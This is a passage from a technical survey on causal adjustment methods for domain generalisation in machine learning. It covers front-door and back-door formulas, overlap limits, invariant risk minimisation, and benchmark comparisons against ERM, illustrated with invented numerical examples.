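where x′ runs over all values of x. It combines two effects. By the second condition, nothing confounds x and m, so the effect of x on m is P(m | x). By the third, adjusting for x gives the effect of m on y, which is the inner sum. That sum is a back-door adjustment in which x′ takes the place of the environment. The first condition allows the two to be chained together.

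Suppose doctors prescribe a drug to half of their patients, mostly the sicker ones, and nobody records how sick each patient was. A blood test finds the drug in 80% of the patients with a prescription and in 20% of the others, who got it elsewhere. The invented recovery rates are:

| | No prescription | Prescription |
|---|---|---|
| No drug in the blood | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Drug in the blood | 0.80 | 0.40 |

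Patients with a prescription recover with probability 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.36, and the others with probability 0.64, so the drug looks harmful. The inner sum is 0.40 without the drug in the blood and 0.60 with it. The front-door formula therefore gives

P(recovery | do(prescription)) = 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56

P(recovery | do(no prescription)) = 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.44

Prescribing the drug raises the recovery rate by 0.12. This figure is valid only if the drug works entirely through the blood, and if the prescription is the only way the severity of the illness affects whether patients take the drug.

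The formula also requires overlap, which *An expanded version of the front door criterion* (2024) states as P(x, m) > 0. Every value of the mediator must occur with every value of x, so in the example, all four cells of the table must contain patients.

Researchers disagree about how often the front-door conditions hold. *Front-door Reducibility* (2025) calls the front-door situation ubiquitous, while *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) reports that empirical researchers have rarely used the criterion and that it is virtually absent from the social sciences. A common worry is that the mediator is also confounded. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) extends the approach to that case.

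### A queue of remembered features

Miao and colleagues call their method the Contrastive Causal Model. Its mediator is "prior knowledge", a queue of features from images that the network processed earlier. The method estimates the terms of the formula as follows:

- P(m | x) comes from the similarity between the new image's feature and each feature in the queue;
- P(x′) comes from how similar an image is to the rest of its batch during training, so that common kinds of image count for more, and is uniform at test time;
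- P(y | x′, m) is the output of a small network that receives a remembered feature and the feature of a batch image.

The training loss is the sum of three terms: ordinary classification, classification with the front-door prediction, and a contrastive term that pulls features of the same class together. Each batch contains images from one domain, which is meant to block the domain's influence.

According to Miao and colleagues, the remaining confounder is the category factor, which influences both the image and the label. For example, this factor could be that the animal is a polar bear. A classifier should detect the category, so if the adjustment removed the association that the category creates between image and label, it would remove the main reason images predict labels.

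Over PACS, Office-Home and a benchmark of camera-trap pictures, the full method averaged 68.4% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for ERM and 67.7% for the best competitor. It averaged 68.1% without the front-door loss and 68.2% without the contrastive term. Another version, which seems from the text to use only the classification loss, averaged 67.6%. Most of the gain over ERM therefore did not come from the front-door loss or the contrastive term. Without the classification loss, average accuracy fell to 11.3%.

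### Borrowing the style of other images

*Causal Inference via Style Transfer for Out-of-distribution Generalisation* rejects the back-door formula because neither of the two confounders it would adjust for is observed. One is domain-specific features, such as the texture of paintings. The other is features not tied to a domain, such as the grey colour of most elephants, which might lead a model to mistake a grey dog for an elephant. A domain label like "art painting" doesn't identify either set of features.

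The method treats the content of an image as the mediator and combines it with the style of other training images x′. One version uses an encoder to turn the images into feature maps h and h′, and then rescales each channel of h:

new h = μ(h′) + σ(h′) × (h − μ(h)) / σ(h)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a channel. A decoder turns the result into a picture with the content of x and roughly the colours and textures of x′. Another version uses a Fourier transform to split images into frequencies, keeps the phase of x, which preserves outlines, and mixes in the amplitude of x′. Both versions average the classifier's predictions for several such pictures and the original, and use this average in place of the front-door formula.

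The training loss applies to this average, so a flexible classifier with enough data learns the ordinary conditional, as with the averaged predictions in earlier sections. Every restyled picture also gets the same label as x. As in DIR-ReID, this assumes that style doesn't affect the label, in which case there would be nothing to adjust for.

An ablation on PACS separates the formula from the extra pictures:

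| Version | Accuracy on the unseen style |
|---|---|
| ERM | 79.5% |
| Restyled pictures as ordinary training data | 84.8% |
| Averaged prediction in training only | 84.9% |
| Averaged prediction in training and testing | 86.8% |

Data augmentation added 5.3 of the 7.3 points gained, the averaged loss added 0.1, and averaging at test time added 1.9. The paper offers a good explanation for the last gain: restyling a test image makes it look more like the training domains. That explanation requires useful style transfer but no mediator. The full method also improved on ERM by 2.2 points on Office-Home and by 7.6 on a digits benchmark.

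### A front-door block for object detectors

*Bridge* avoids the back-door formula for a similar reason: some confounders, such as lighting and objects that often appear together, are unobserved or hard to measure. It also avoids dictionaries of confounders, which require separate clustering or a similar step. Bridge adds a block to an object detector built on a large pretrained vision model with fixed weights.

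The block uses the geometric-mean approximation to move both averages of the front-door formula inside the network. What remains to be estimated is the average input feature E[x′] and the average mediator E[m | x]. The mediator is a convolution of the input features, and the block's output is

estimate of E[x′] + estimate of E[m | x] + m

The true E[x′] is the same for every image, but Bridge computes its estimate from the current image. It reweights the image's features and projects them onto a small set of learned basis vectors. The projection discards whatever the basis can't represent, so the block filters the image's own features and doesn't average over other images.

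The filter works well. The table gives mean average precision with DINOv3, a recent vision model, on five tests in unseen conditions. The middle column shows a front-door module from earlier work, rebuilt for the paper's comparison.

| Test | Detector alone | Earlier front-door module | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different cameras | 57.8 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| Fog | 57.7 | 60.5 | 61.6 |
| Driving in varied weather | 48.6 | 48.2 | 50.8 |
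| Drone pictures in fog and darkness | 47.1 | 46.8 | 48.4 |
| Artistic images | 72.7 | 71.6 | 73.3 |

The formula can't explain Bridge's gains, because the earlier module derives from the same formula and lowered precision on three of the five tests. In the fog test, the learned basis alone raised precision from 57.7 to 60.9. The component meant to gather information from many training images added another 0.7.

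### Whether a learned feature can be a mediator

The style-transfer paper argues that the content of an image, m, meets all three front-door conditions. Annotators choose a label by looking only at the content, so the image affects the label only through m. The network computes m only from the image, so no confounder affects m. The only back-door path from m to the label therefore runs through the image, and conditioning on the image blocks it.

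A feature computed from the image has exactly one value for each image, so overlap fails. For a given m, the data contain only images x′ whose content is m, and P(y | x′, m) is undefined for all others. In the drug example, this would happen if the blood test found the drug in every patient with a prescription and in nobody else. Two of the four combinations of prescription and test result would have no patients, and the data couldn't distinguish a harmful drug from a harmless one given to sicker patients.

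Adding random noise to the feature would fill the empty cells, but it would also reveal a deeper problem. The annotators chose the labels without seeing the network's features, so the noise can't have influenced them. P(y | x′, m) would then equal P(y | x′), and the front-door formula would give

Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′) P(x′) = P(y)

The correct answer would be the label's overall frequency, whatever the image shows, because changing a number inside a network doesn't affect a label that someone has already recorded.

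One possible defense is that m stands for the content the annotators perceived, and the network's feature only measures it. But if the label depends only on that content, P(y | x′, m) equals P(y | m), and the formula reduces to the ordinary conditional P(y | x). This argument for the first condition therefore leaves no confounding for the adjustment to remove.

A usable mediator would have to be recorded outside the network. Suppose radiologists write down findings from an X-ray, and another doctor makes the diagnosis from these notes without seeing the image. The findings are then a real step between image and diagnosis, and they can vary for the same image because radiologists sometimes disagree. The front-door formula could apply even if the hospital influences both the images and the diagnoses in unrecorded ways, provided that the hospital affects the findings only through the image.

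## What finite training data can and cannot estimate

Overlap also fails for the back-door formula when x is a whole image. Suppose a developer trains on photographs, cartoons and sketches, and wants the adjusted probability that a particular photograph shows a dog. One term of the sum is P(dog | this photograph, sketch), the share of dogs among sketches identical to the photograph. No such sketches exist, and collecting more sketches won't produce any.

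A network that takes the style as a second input still outputs a number for a photograph labelled "sketch". But no training example has that combination, so two networks can give the same outputs on every training example and completely different outputs for this one. If the correct probability for this picture among photographs is 0.9, the photograph term contributes 0.9/3 = 0.30 to the sum. The probabilities for the other two styles could each be anything from 0 to 1, so the data show only that the adjusted value lies between 0.30 and 0.97.

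A particular photograph x probably occurs only once in the training data, but other photographs resemble it, so we can estimate P(y | x, photograph) by assuming that similar photographs have similar labels. Estimating P(y | x, sketch) would require an assumption about how the domain label "sketch" changes the meaning of a photograph, and we can't use the data to test any such assumption.

### The dilemma for learned features

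A learned feature m can restore overlap by leaving out whatever distinguishes the environments. Floppy ears, for example, occur in photographs, cartoons and sketches. But leaving out this information also removes the reason to adjust, because with two environments, the gap between the ordinary and adjusted predictions equals the difference between the environments' label probabilities at m, multiplied by how much observing m changes the probability of each environment.

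If m carries no information about the environment, the second factor is zero and no adjustment is necessary. If m completely determines the environment, the second factor is at its maximum, but there is no data to estimate one of the two probabilities in the first factor. The adjustment is therefore useful only for features that occur in both environments but are more common in one.

In the airline and restaurant reviews, adjustment becomes harder to estimate as it becomes more necessary. Suppose we have 500 reviews from each site. We keep the share of restaurant reviews that mention food at 90% and vary the share of airline reviews that do. The last two columns are for reviews that mention food.

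| Airline reviews that mention food | Expected number | Ordinary minus adjusted value | Standard error of adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 450 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 150 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 50 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.25 | no estimate |

### Five reviews with half the weight

In the 1% row, about five of the 1,000 reviews come from the airline site and mention food. The true probability that such a review is positive is 0.30, so the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 5) = 0.20. The adjustment gives the airline site a weight of one half, so these reviews contribute 0.10 to the standard error of the adjusted value. The true effect of mentioning food is only 0.20. With the error from the other reviews included, a 95% interval for the effect runs from about −0.01 to 0.41. In about one dataset in six, none of the five reviews would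 be positive, and the adjusted value would be near 0.40 instead of 0.55.

Ordinary training gives the same five reviews a weight of about 0.01, so their error barely affects the estimate. The ordinary conditional is 0.79, with a standard error of 0.02. But it differs from the adjusted value by 0.24, so if the developer wants the adjusted value, the noisy adjusted estimate is usually closer.

Reducing the standard error of the adjusted value to 0.02 would take about 130 airline reviews that mention food, or 26,000 reviews in total at the same mixture. Searching the airline site for reviews that mention food and labeling only those would take much less work. Selecting examples by x and e doesn't change P(y | x, e), so the extra reviews introduce no bias as long as the developer keeps the original weights P(e).

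The general rule is that the variance of the adjusted value for n examples is about

(1/n) Σ_e P(e) × var(y | x, e) / P(x | e)

For the 1% row this gives 0.0106, whose square root is the 0.10 found above. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) discusses a lower bound of the same form for estimates of a medical treatment's effect. There, the probability of receiving the treatment replaces P(x | e), and the bound grows without limit as this probability approaches zero. No estimator can avoid this without further assumptions about the outcome.

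### Why overlap gets harder with more features

D'Amour and colleagues also prove that overlap becomes a stronger assumption as the number of measurements grows. They compare treated and untreated people, but the mathematics needs only two groups, which can just as well be two environments. Strict overlap means that for some η above zero,

η ≤ P(e=1 | x) ≤ 1 − η for every x

For the mention of food in the original example, η is 0.1, because a review that mentions food has a 10% chance of coming from the airline site. If x consists of p measurements and the two groups are equally large, strict overlap implies that

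average gap between group means ≤ √(v/p) × √(1/(η(1−η)) − 4)

Here v is the smaller of the two groups' maximum variances. A group's maximum variance is the largest variance that any weighted combination of its measurements can have when the squared weights add up to 1. If the measurements are independent and each has a variance of 1, v is 1.

With a single measurement and η = 0.1, the means can differ by up to 2.67 standard deviations. The mention of food reaches this limit, since its means are 0.1 and 0.9 and its standard deviation is 0.3. With 384 independent measurements, which is the length of the Sentence-BERT vectors in the clinical-notes experiments, the average gap between the means is at most 0.14 standard deviations, and with 10,000 it is at most 0.03.

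The bound shrinks because several clues together identify the site more reliably than one. If a review mentions food, the odds are 9 to 1 that it comes from the restaurant site. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises the odds to 81 to 1. Weak clues can also identify the site if there are enough of them. Suppose each of 100 words appears in 45% of airline reviews and 55% of restaurant reviews, independently of the others. Counting how many of them a review contains identifies the site with about 84% accuracy. With 400 such words, the accuracy is about 98%.

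The bound need not shrink if the measurements are strongly correlated, because v can then grow as fast as p. Overlap can also hold if the environments differ only through a simple summary of the input. For example, if two hospitals' X-rays differed only because one hospital had older patients, overlap in age would be enough, however many pixels the images had. This condition would fail if a scanner left its own mark on every image.

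D'Amour and colleagues point out that a normally distributed feature satisfies strict overlap only if its distribution is identical in both groups. If the means differ at all, extreme values almost certainly come from one particular group. The adjusted value still exists, but the general guarantees of precision don't apply.

A domain classifier can partly check overlap. Under strict overlap, no classifier can identify the environment more than 1 − η of the time, so an accuracy of 99% shows that η is at most 0.01. Low accuracy, however, does not establish that overlap holds. If a tenth of the images carry a mark that reveals the hospital and the rest carry no clue, the best classifier is right only 55% of the time, yet overlap fails completely for that tenth.

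Statisticians often respond to poor overlap by trimming, which means dropping the examples that are very unlikely to have come from one of the groups. The share they can keep is at most the error rate of the best domain classifier divided by the required η. With a 1% error rate and η = 0.1, they must drop at least 90% of the data. The result then describes only the remaining examples, but a model for a new hospital must also classify X-rays like the ones that were dropped.

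D'Amour and colleagues suggest modifying the measurements instead, so that they carry less information about the group while still controlling for confounding. Learning domain-invariant features is a similar attempt, and it runs into the same dilemma.

### What the weights stand for

P(e) usually reflects how someone assembled a dataset rather than a fact about the world. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, 57% of the available clinical notes came from Washington because that was the larger of two collections. There is no reason to expect the same proportions at a hospital that adopts the model.

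The two review sites each have a weight of one half. If the restaurant site had supplied 90% of the reviews instead, the adjusted values would be

P(y=1 | do(x=0)) = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.55

P(y=1 | do(x=1)) = 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.75

With equal weights, the two probabilities were 0.35 and 0.55. They are now 0.55 and 0.75, even though the positive rates on each site have not changed. The increase of 0.20 in each equals the effect of mentioning food. A classifier that picks the more likely label would now classify every review as positive.

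The difference between the two values remains 0.20 only because food has the same effect on both sites. If the effects differ, the weights can determine whether the adjusted effect is positive or negative. Suppose the word "hot" raises the probability of a positive review by 0.30 for books and lowers it by 0.30 for computer parts. The adjusted effect is +0.24 if 90% of the reviews are about books, and −0.24 if 90% are about computer parts.

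More data won't show which weights are right. A developer who can forecast the mixture of environments the model will meet in use should choose weights to match it. Otherwise, reporting the range of adjusted values across all possible weights is more honest. For reviews that mention food, that range is 0.30 to 0.80. If the predicted label is the same in every environment, the choice of weights doesn't affect it.

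The sum also omits the environment where the developer wants to use the model. If a share w of future reviews comes from a new site, the correct average is

(1 − w) Σ_e P(y | x, e) P(e) + w P(y | x, new site)

and the training data contain no examples for the last term. In domain generalisation, w is often 1, so the back-door sum drops out altogether unless the developer assumes some connection between the old sites and the new one.

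One such assumption is that all the sites are random draws from a larger population of sites. The average over the training sites then estimates the average over that population, but its precision depends on the number of sites. For reviews that mention food, the two training sites have positive rates of 0.30 and 0.80, which gives a standard deviation of 0.35 and a standard error of 0.25 for their average. The usual 95% interval for a mean of two observations would be wider than the range from 0 to 1, and more reviews from the same two sites wouldn't narrow it.

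### How many environments are enough

Methods that look for a stable feature also need enough environments, because they recognise a nuisance by how its relation to the label changes across environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse this requirement for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a feature on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. They assume unlimited examples from each environment, so their results concern only the number of environments.

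In this model, the label y is +1 or −1. Stable features have mean yμ_c in every environment, while nuisance features have mean yμ_e, which varies with the environment. Both kinds of features are normally distributed, and the input is a fixed transformation of them. When the transformation is linear, IRM recovers the best predictor based on the stable features if and only if there are more environments than nuisance dimensions.

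A small example shows what goes wrong. Let y be +1 for cows and −1 for camels, in equal numbers, and let the nuisances be the greenness of the background and the brightness of the light. Each has a variance of 1, and the two are independent given the label. The table gives their means for cows, and the means for camels have the same size but the opposite sign.

| Environment | Greenness | Brightness | Sum |
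|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Training 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| New | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

Each nuisance alone relates to the label differently in the two training environments, so IRM would reject it. Their sum relates to the label in the same way in both. A classifier that uses only the sum is optimal and 76% accurate in both training environments, but 24% accurate in the new one. A third training environment with means of 0.5 and 0.1 would show that the sum's relation to the label is unstable, and no other combination of the two nuisances would have the same relation to the label in all three.

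In general, each environment adds one equation that a combination of nuisances has to satisfy. If there are no more environments than nuisance dimensions, and the environments' means are linearly independent, some combination satisfies every equation. Adding this combination to the stable features lowers the training loss, so IRM selects it. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a predictor using only nuisances can outperform the stable predictor in training environments where the nuisances are informative enough. Domain-generalisation benchmarks often have three to five training environments, but photographs can probably differ in many more ways.

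The result for nonlinear transformations is more pessimistic. A predictor can use only stable features close to the centres of the training environments, which are the average values of the nuisances for each label, and all features everywhere else. With 100 nuisance dimensions and a boundary at about 1.4 times an example's typical distance from its centre, at most four training examples in a million fall outside the boundary. The IRM penalty is therefore tiny, and the predictor looks almost perfectly invariant. In an environment far from all the training environments, nearly every example falls outside the boundary, and the predictor behaves like one from ordinary training. It can be wrong on about 97% of examples there if the nuisances' relation to the label reverses strongly enough.

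This proves that a bad solution with a very good score exists, but not that gradient training will find it, and a real network may well learn a simpler rule. Even so, a low IRM penalty is not enough to show that the network has learned the stable features.

Kamath et al. (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that IRM can generalise worse than ordinary training even when it has the exact distributions. They also describe it as "extremely fragile to sampling", so limited data causes further problems.

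Later algorithms can need fewer environments because they use more of the data's assumed structure. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) keeps the linear version of Rosenfeld and colleagues' model. Its ISR-Mean algorithm averages the positive examples in each environment. The stable features have the same average everywhere, so the averages differ only in nuisance directions. The algorithm finds these directions, removes them and trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. ISR-Mean needs as many environments as IRM but avoids its difficult optimisation problem.

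The other main algorithm, ISR-Cov, compares covariance matrices, which describe how the measurements vary, individually and together. If the variance of the nuisances differs between two environments, subtracting one matrix from the other cancels the stable features and leaves only the nuisances. Two environments are then enough, however many nuisances there are.

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) allows the nuisances' covariances to vary in a more general, partly random way. Each round of its algorithm uses a fresh group of environments and keeps as many directions as possible whose covariances match across the group. A nuisance combination that matches by chance in one group is unlikely to match in the next. The number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the number of nuisance dimensions, while ordinary training and IRM can still fail when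 environments don't outnumber nuisance dimensions.

| Method | Environments needed for d nuisance dimensions | Main assumption about the nuisances |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | d + 1 | Means and variances vary in a general way |
| ISR-Mean | d + 1 | Means vary in a general way |
| ISR-Mean for k classes | about d/k + 1 | Means also vary between classes in a general way |
| Iterative feature matching | Proportional to log d, apart from smaller factors | Covariances have a random part |
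| ISR-Cov | 2 | Variances differ between the two environments |

All these guarantees assume a linear model and unlimited examples. The guarantees for the classification methods in the table also require the stable features to have the same distribution within each label in every domain, which matches the anti-causal graph of Wang and Veitch. This requirement can fail when the input causes the label.

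With real sample sizes, the method that needs the fewest environments may need the most examples. Suppose a nuisance has a variance of 1.0 in one environment and 1.1 in the other, with 250 positive examples from each. The standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.13, more than the true difference of 0.1, so ISR-Cov would struggle to distinguish the nuisance from a stable feature. The ISR-Cov paper notes this problem and proposes a version that combines several pairs of environments. Chen and colleagues mention an algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments in their model, but reject it as extremely brittle. They tested their main algorithm with 3 stable and 32 nuisance features, using 1,000 examples from each of 3 to 15 environments. It was more accurate than ordinary training and IRM for the same number of environments.

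Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, give a condition that doesn't require a linear model. A predictor that is optimal in every training environment also generalises if those environments together contain every possible combination of causal and nuisance factors. The data must include a cow on a beach, a camel on grass, and every other such combination. With 10 kinds of animal and 10 nuisances that each have two values, there are 10,240 combinations. Vuong and colleagues point out that nobody can verify such a condition from a few environments. The factors are also unobserved, so a developer can't count the missing combinations.

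### Confounders with many dimensions

A hospital's name is a single variable, but it may stand for many conditions, such as the scanner, its settings and the patient's position. If z is a list of 20 such conditions with two values each, the back-door sum has more than a million terms. *High Dimensional Causal Inference with Variational Backdoor Adjustment* (Israel, Grover and Van den Broeck, 2023) proposes a way to approximate such sums when the confounder, the input and the outcome are all high-dimensional.

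The obvious approximation is to draw random values of z and average P(y | x, z). If y is an image, this works badly, because almost every random z makes that particular image extremely improbable. The average then depends on a few rare draws. Israel and colleagues instead train an encoder q(z | x, y) to propose values of z that fit the given x and y, and use the lower bound

log P(y | do(x)) ≥ E_q[log P(z) + log P(y | x, z) − log q(z | x, y)]

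CaNet, the graph method with inferred environments, uses a similar bound. Here, though, z is recorded for every training example, and the training has two phases:

1. Fit models of P(z), P(y | x, z) and q(z | x, y) separately to the recorded data.
2. Freeze the first two models and adjust only the encoder, to make the bound as tight as possible.

Freezing the models is essential because, as Israel and colleagues prove, training all three together on the bound can give the ordinary conditional instead of the adjusted one. In their example, z is a fair coin toss, and y = 1 has a probability of 3/4 if x and z are both 0 and 1/2 otherwise. x = 0 is more common when z = 0, so the ordinary conditional at x = 0 is 0.67 rather than the adjusted value of 0.625. The ordinary conditional fits the observed outcomes better, and joint training can reach it by learning to ignore z. The same failure occurs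 when a developer trains an average inside a network.

Only one of the tests has a known correct answer. It uses normally distributed variables with 15 dimensions, each of which is a separate linear problem. The second phase reduced the error in the average log-probability from 5.58 to 1.89 nats. One nat is a factor of about 2.7, so an error of 1.89 nats still means a probability density wrong by a factor of 6.6. With a different distribution of z, the error fell from 11.74 to 7.51 nats, still a factor of about 1,800.

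In a second test, z is an image of a digit, x is an image of the next digit, and y shows the two side by side. The training data contain only consecutive pairs, such as 3 and 4. The adjusted model correctly gave other pairs, such as 3 and 9, a higher probability than an ordinary model did. Overlap fails because 3 and 9 never occur together in training, so the result depends on the network's ability to extrapolate. The network can extrapolate in this test because the rule is just to copy both images. The relation between a photograph and a diagnosis may not follow such a simple rule.

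The third test, which uses chest X-rays with artificial tumours, does have overlap. The confounder z is the first scan, x marks the place a doctor treats, and y is the scan after treatment. In the training data, the doctor chooses the correct lung 60% of the time. Israel and colleagues varied this rate in the test data, and the estimated likelihood hardly changed, as they expected of an adjusted estimate. They had no correct values to compare it with.

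For ordinary classification, the elaborate bound is usually unnecessary. If y is a class label, P(y | x, z) lies between 0 and 1 for every z, so averaging over 10,000 randomly drawn values of z gives a standard error of at most 0.005, whatever the dimension of z. These values can come from the training examples. With a model of P(y | x, z), it is easy to estimate the sum, but the model is hard to learn for combinations of x and z that are rare or absent in the training data.

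A causal quantity can also be called intractable because data are missing. *Robust Domain Generalisation with Causal Invariant Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie, 2024) includes the training set in its causal graph because the same hidden factors influence the training images and the new image. A prediction that carries over fully to any domain would require intervening on both. The resulting front-door adjustment formula contains an integral over all possible sets of training images.

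Gendron and colleagues postulate that this integral is intractable because computing it would require access to every possible input domain. They say sampling could estimate it but would defeat the purpose of generalising from limited information. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the calculation would take too long.

They therefore estimate a weaker quantity that leaves the training set as it is. Their network averages its predictions over 16 random sets of weights and 16 other images from the current data. Averaging over four other images worked much better than using one, while the number of weight sets hardly affected accuracy, so the sampling was manageable. By their analysis, though, two of the four parts of this weaker formula still depend on the domain. The full method raised accuracy from 59.9% to 64.6% on slightly shifted versions of CIFAR-10, a collection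 of small photographs, and by 2.4 points on the unshifted images.

### When the data are sufficient

The adjustment is easiest to estimate when there are a few discrete environments, every example has an environment label, and the same feature values occur in every environment. Landeiro and Culotta's Twitter experiment came close to these conditions because it had correct gender labels and many words that both groups used.

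For a feature with only a few values, simple counts can be enough to estimate the adjusted probabilities. About 100 examples of a feature value, divided evenly among equally weighted environments, give a standard error of at most 0.05. But 20 words that are each present or absent produce more than a million possible feature values, and most of them will never occur in a normal dataset. Estimating probabilities for those values requires a model that uses data from other strata.

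D'Amour and colleagues explain that if a treatment has the same effect on everyone, overlap is necessary in only part of the population, and the estimate from that part applies to the rest. Landeiro and Culotta's logistic regression builds in this kind of assumption by giving each word one weight for both groups.

In the example with five airline reviews that mention food, suppose a mention of food adds the same amount to the positive rate on both sites. In the restaurant reviews, the rate rises from 0.60 to 0.80. Adding this 0.20 to the rate of 0.10 for airline reviews that don't mention food gives 0.30, the correct value, with a standard error of 0.07 instead of 0.20. The calculation doesn't use the five reviews, so it would work even if no airline reviews mentioned food.

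The extra precision depends on logistic regression's assumption that a mention of food multiplies the odds by the same factor on both sites. That factor is 2.67 in the restaurant reviews, which gives an airline rate of 0.23 and an adjusted value of 0.51 instead of 0.55. The two models give similar results because they differ only in how they extend a pattern from one site to a closely related case. If the five reviews were missing, no test on the remaining data could show which model was right for the airline site. Finding out would require airline reviews that mention food.

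## Whether these methods improve accuracy on new domains

A developer has no labelled data from a new environment, so researchers simulate this by holding out one of their environments. They train on the others, measure accuracy on the held-out one, repeat this for each environment and average the results.

### What makes a comparison fair

To compare methods on equal terms, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a test suite called DomainBed, with nine methods and seven image datasets. It follows four rules:

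- all methods use the same network and the same data augmentation on a given dataset;
- every method gets 20 random settings of its tuning parameters for each hidden environment;
- a rule fixed in advance chooses among the 20 resulting models;
- the whole study runs three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so that the error bars include luck in tuning.

One rule for choosing among the 20 models picks the one with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments. Another holds out each training environment in turn and picks the settings that do best on the held-out environments. A third uses labelled examples from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept this as a valid benchmark because a developer wouldn't have those examples. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the seven datasets, and separately for coloured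 digits. CORAL matches the means and covariances of features across environments.

| Method | All datasets, chosen on training environments | All datasets, chosen on test environment | Coloured digits, chosen on training environments | Coloured digits, chosen on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 66.0 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
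| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4 | 68.2 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| Class-conditional adversarial training | 66.1 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 62.0 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |

In a 2020 comparison that used the same model selection rule for every method, none beat the average accuracy of empirical risk minimization (ERM) by more than one point. This result changed how researchers judged the field.

On the coloured digits, IRM beat ERM by almost 12 points, but only when the settings were chosen using test data. Any method that removes a useful clue faces this problem. A model that ignores colour is less accurate on the training environments, so selecting models by validation accuracy there tends to rule it out. In the airline and restaurant example, selecting by validation on the two known sites would likewise favour the ordinary prediction of 0.75 over the adjusted 0.55.

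The strength of the baseline affects these comparisons as much as model selection does. In DomainBed, ERM reached 85.7% on PACS, above the previous best published result of 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this is due to their larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, which they note might also improve rival methods. Across the papers on style transfer, causal matching and Contrastive-ACE, ERM's accuracy on PACS varies by about 7 points, roughly as much as the largest gain any of them reports on that dataset.

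Papers still commonly copy baseline results from earlier work instead of rerunning the methods. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), for example, copies most of its comparison figures. This saves a lot of computation, but any difference in tuning then looks like a difference between methods.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

ERM has remained hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists several studies that found this, including one from 2025 in which ERM++, a better-tuned version, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed.

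Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar test on models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks. For each method, they tried the default settings and ten random alternatives, chose the settings that did best on the training environments, and retrained with those settings on two more random seeds.

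Two of their nine methods are especially relevant here. JAT uses gradient reversal to remove domain information, as in domain-adversarial training. MOOSA instead trains the network on extra tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another and solving jigsaw puzzles. The table shows average accuracy (%) on the hidden environments.

| Task | ERM | JAT | MOOSA | Trained on the test environment |
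|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in three kitchens, video and sound | 59.8 | 63.0 | 63.8 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, video and sound | 68.9 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6 | 66.1 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, which understates some of their own results. There are ten averages, including those for the other combinations of video, sound and motion in the two action datasets. JAT beat ERM in all ten, by 0.5 to 4.1 points, so removing domain information probably helps a little on these tasks. But MOOSA also beat ERM in all ten, by 1.0 to 8.3 points, and its additional tasks don't aim at independence from the environment. Both methods remain far below a model trained on the test environment.

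### When pretraining has already covered the new domain

Most image classifiers now start from a network such as CLIP, trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. Those pictures include sketches, cartoons and paintings, so a style that a benchmark holds out for testing may already have appeared in the network's training data.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how much this matters. Before any further training, they scored each test picture by the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and for its correct label, written as a phrase like "a photo of a dog". They removed pictures with very low scores, which often had wrong labels, and those with very high scores, which often contained the label as text. They divided the rest into well-aligned (higher-scoring) and poorly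 aligned (lower-scoring) pictures and tested models on both groups, using five of the DomainBed datasets. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Trained on all environments | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

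Ordinary training on the benchmark made CLIP worse, because the network lost some of what it had already learned. CLIPood limits this by averaging the new weights with the original ones, and it did much better. CORAL, the only method in the comparison designed to learn domain-invariant features, did slightly worse than ERM. However, Teterwak and colleagues used the settings that each method's developers recommend, so the methods weren't tuned equally.

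Poorly aligned pictures are also inherently harder, often because the object is small. Even the model trained on all environments lost 15 points on them. But CLIPood trailed that model by 6 points on well-aligned pictures and by 19 on poorly aligned ones, so difficulty alone doesn't explain its drop. The gap was widest on Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, where CLIPood scored 19.9% on the poorly aligned ones and the model trained on all environments scored 83.2%.

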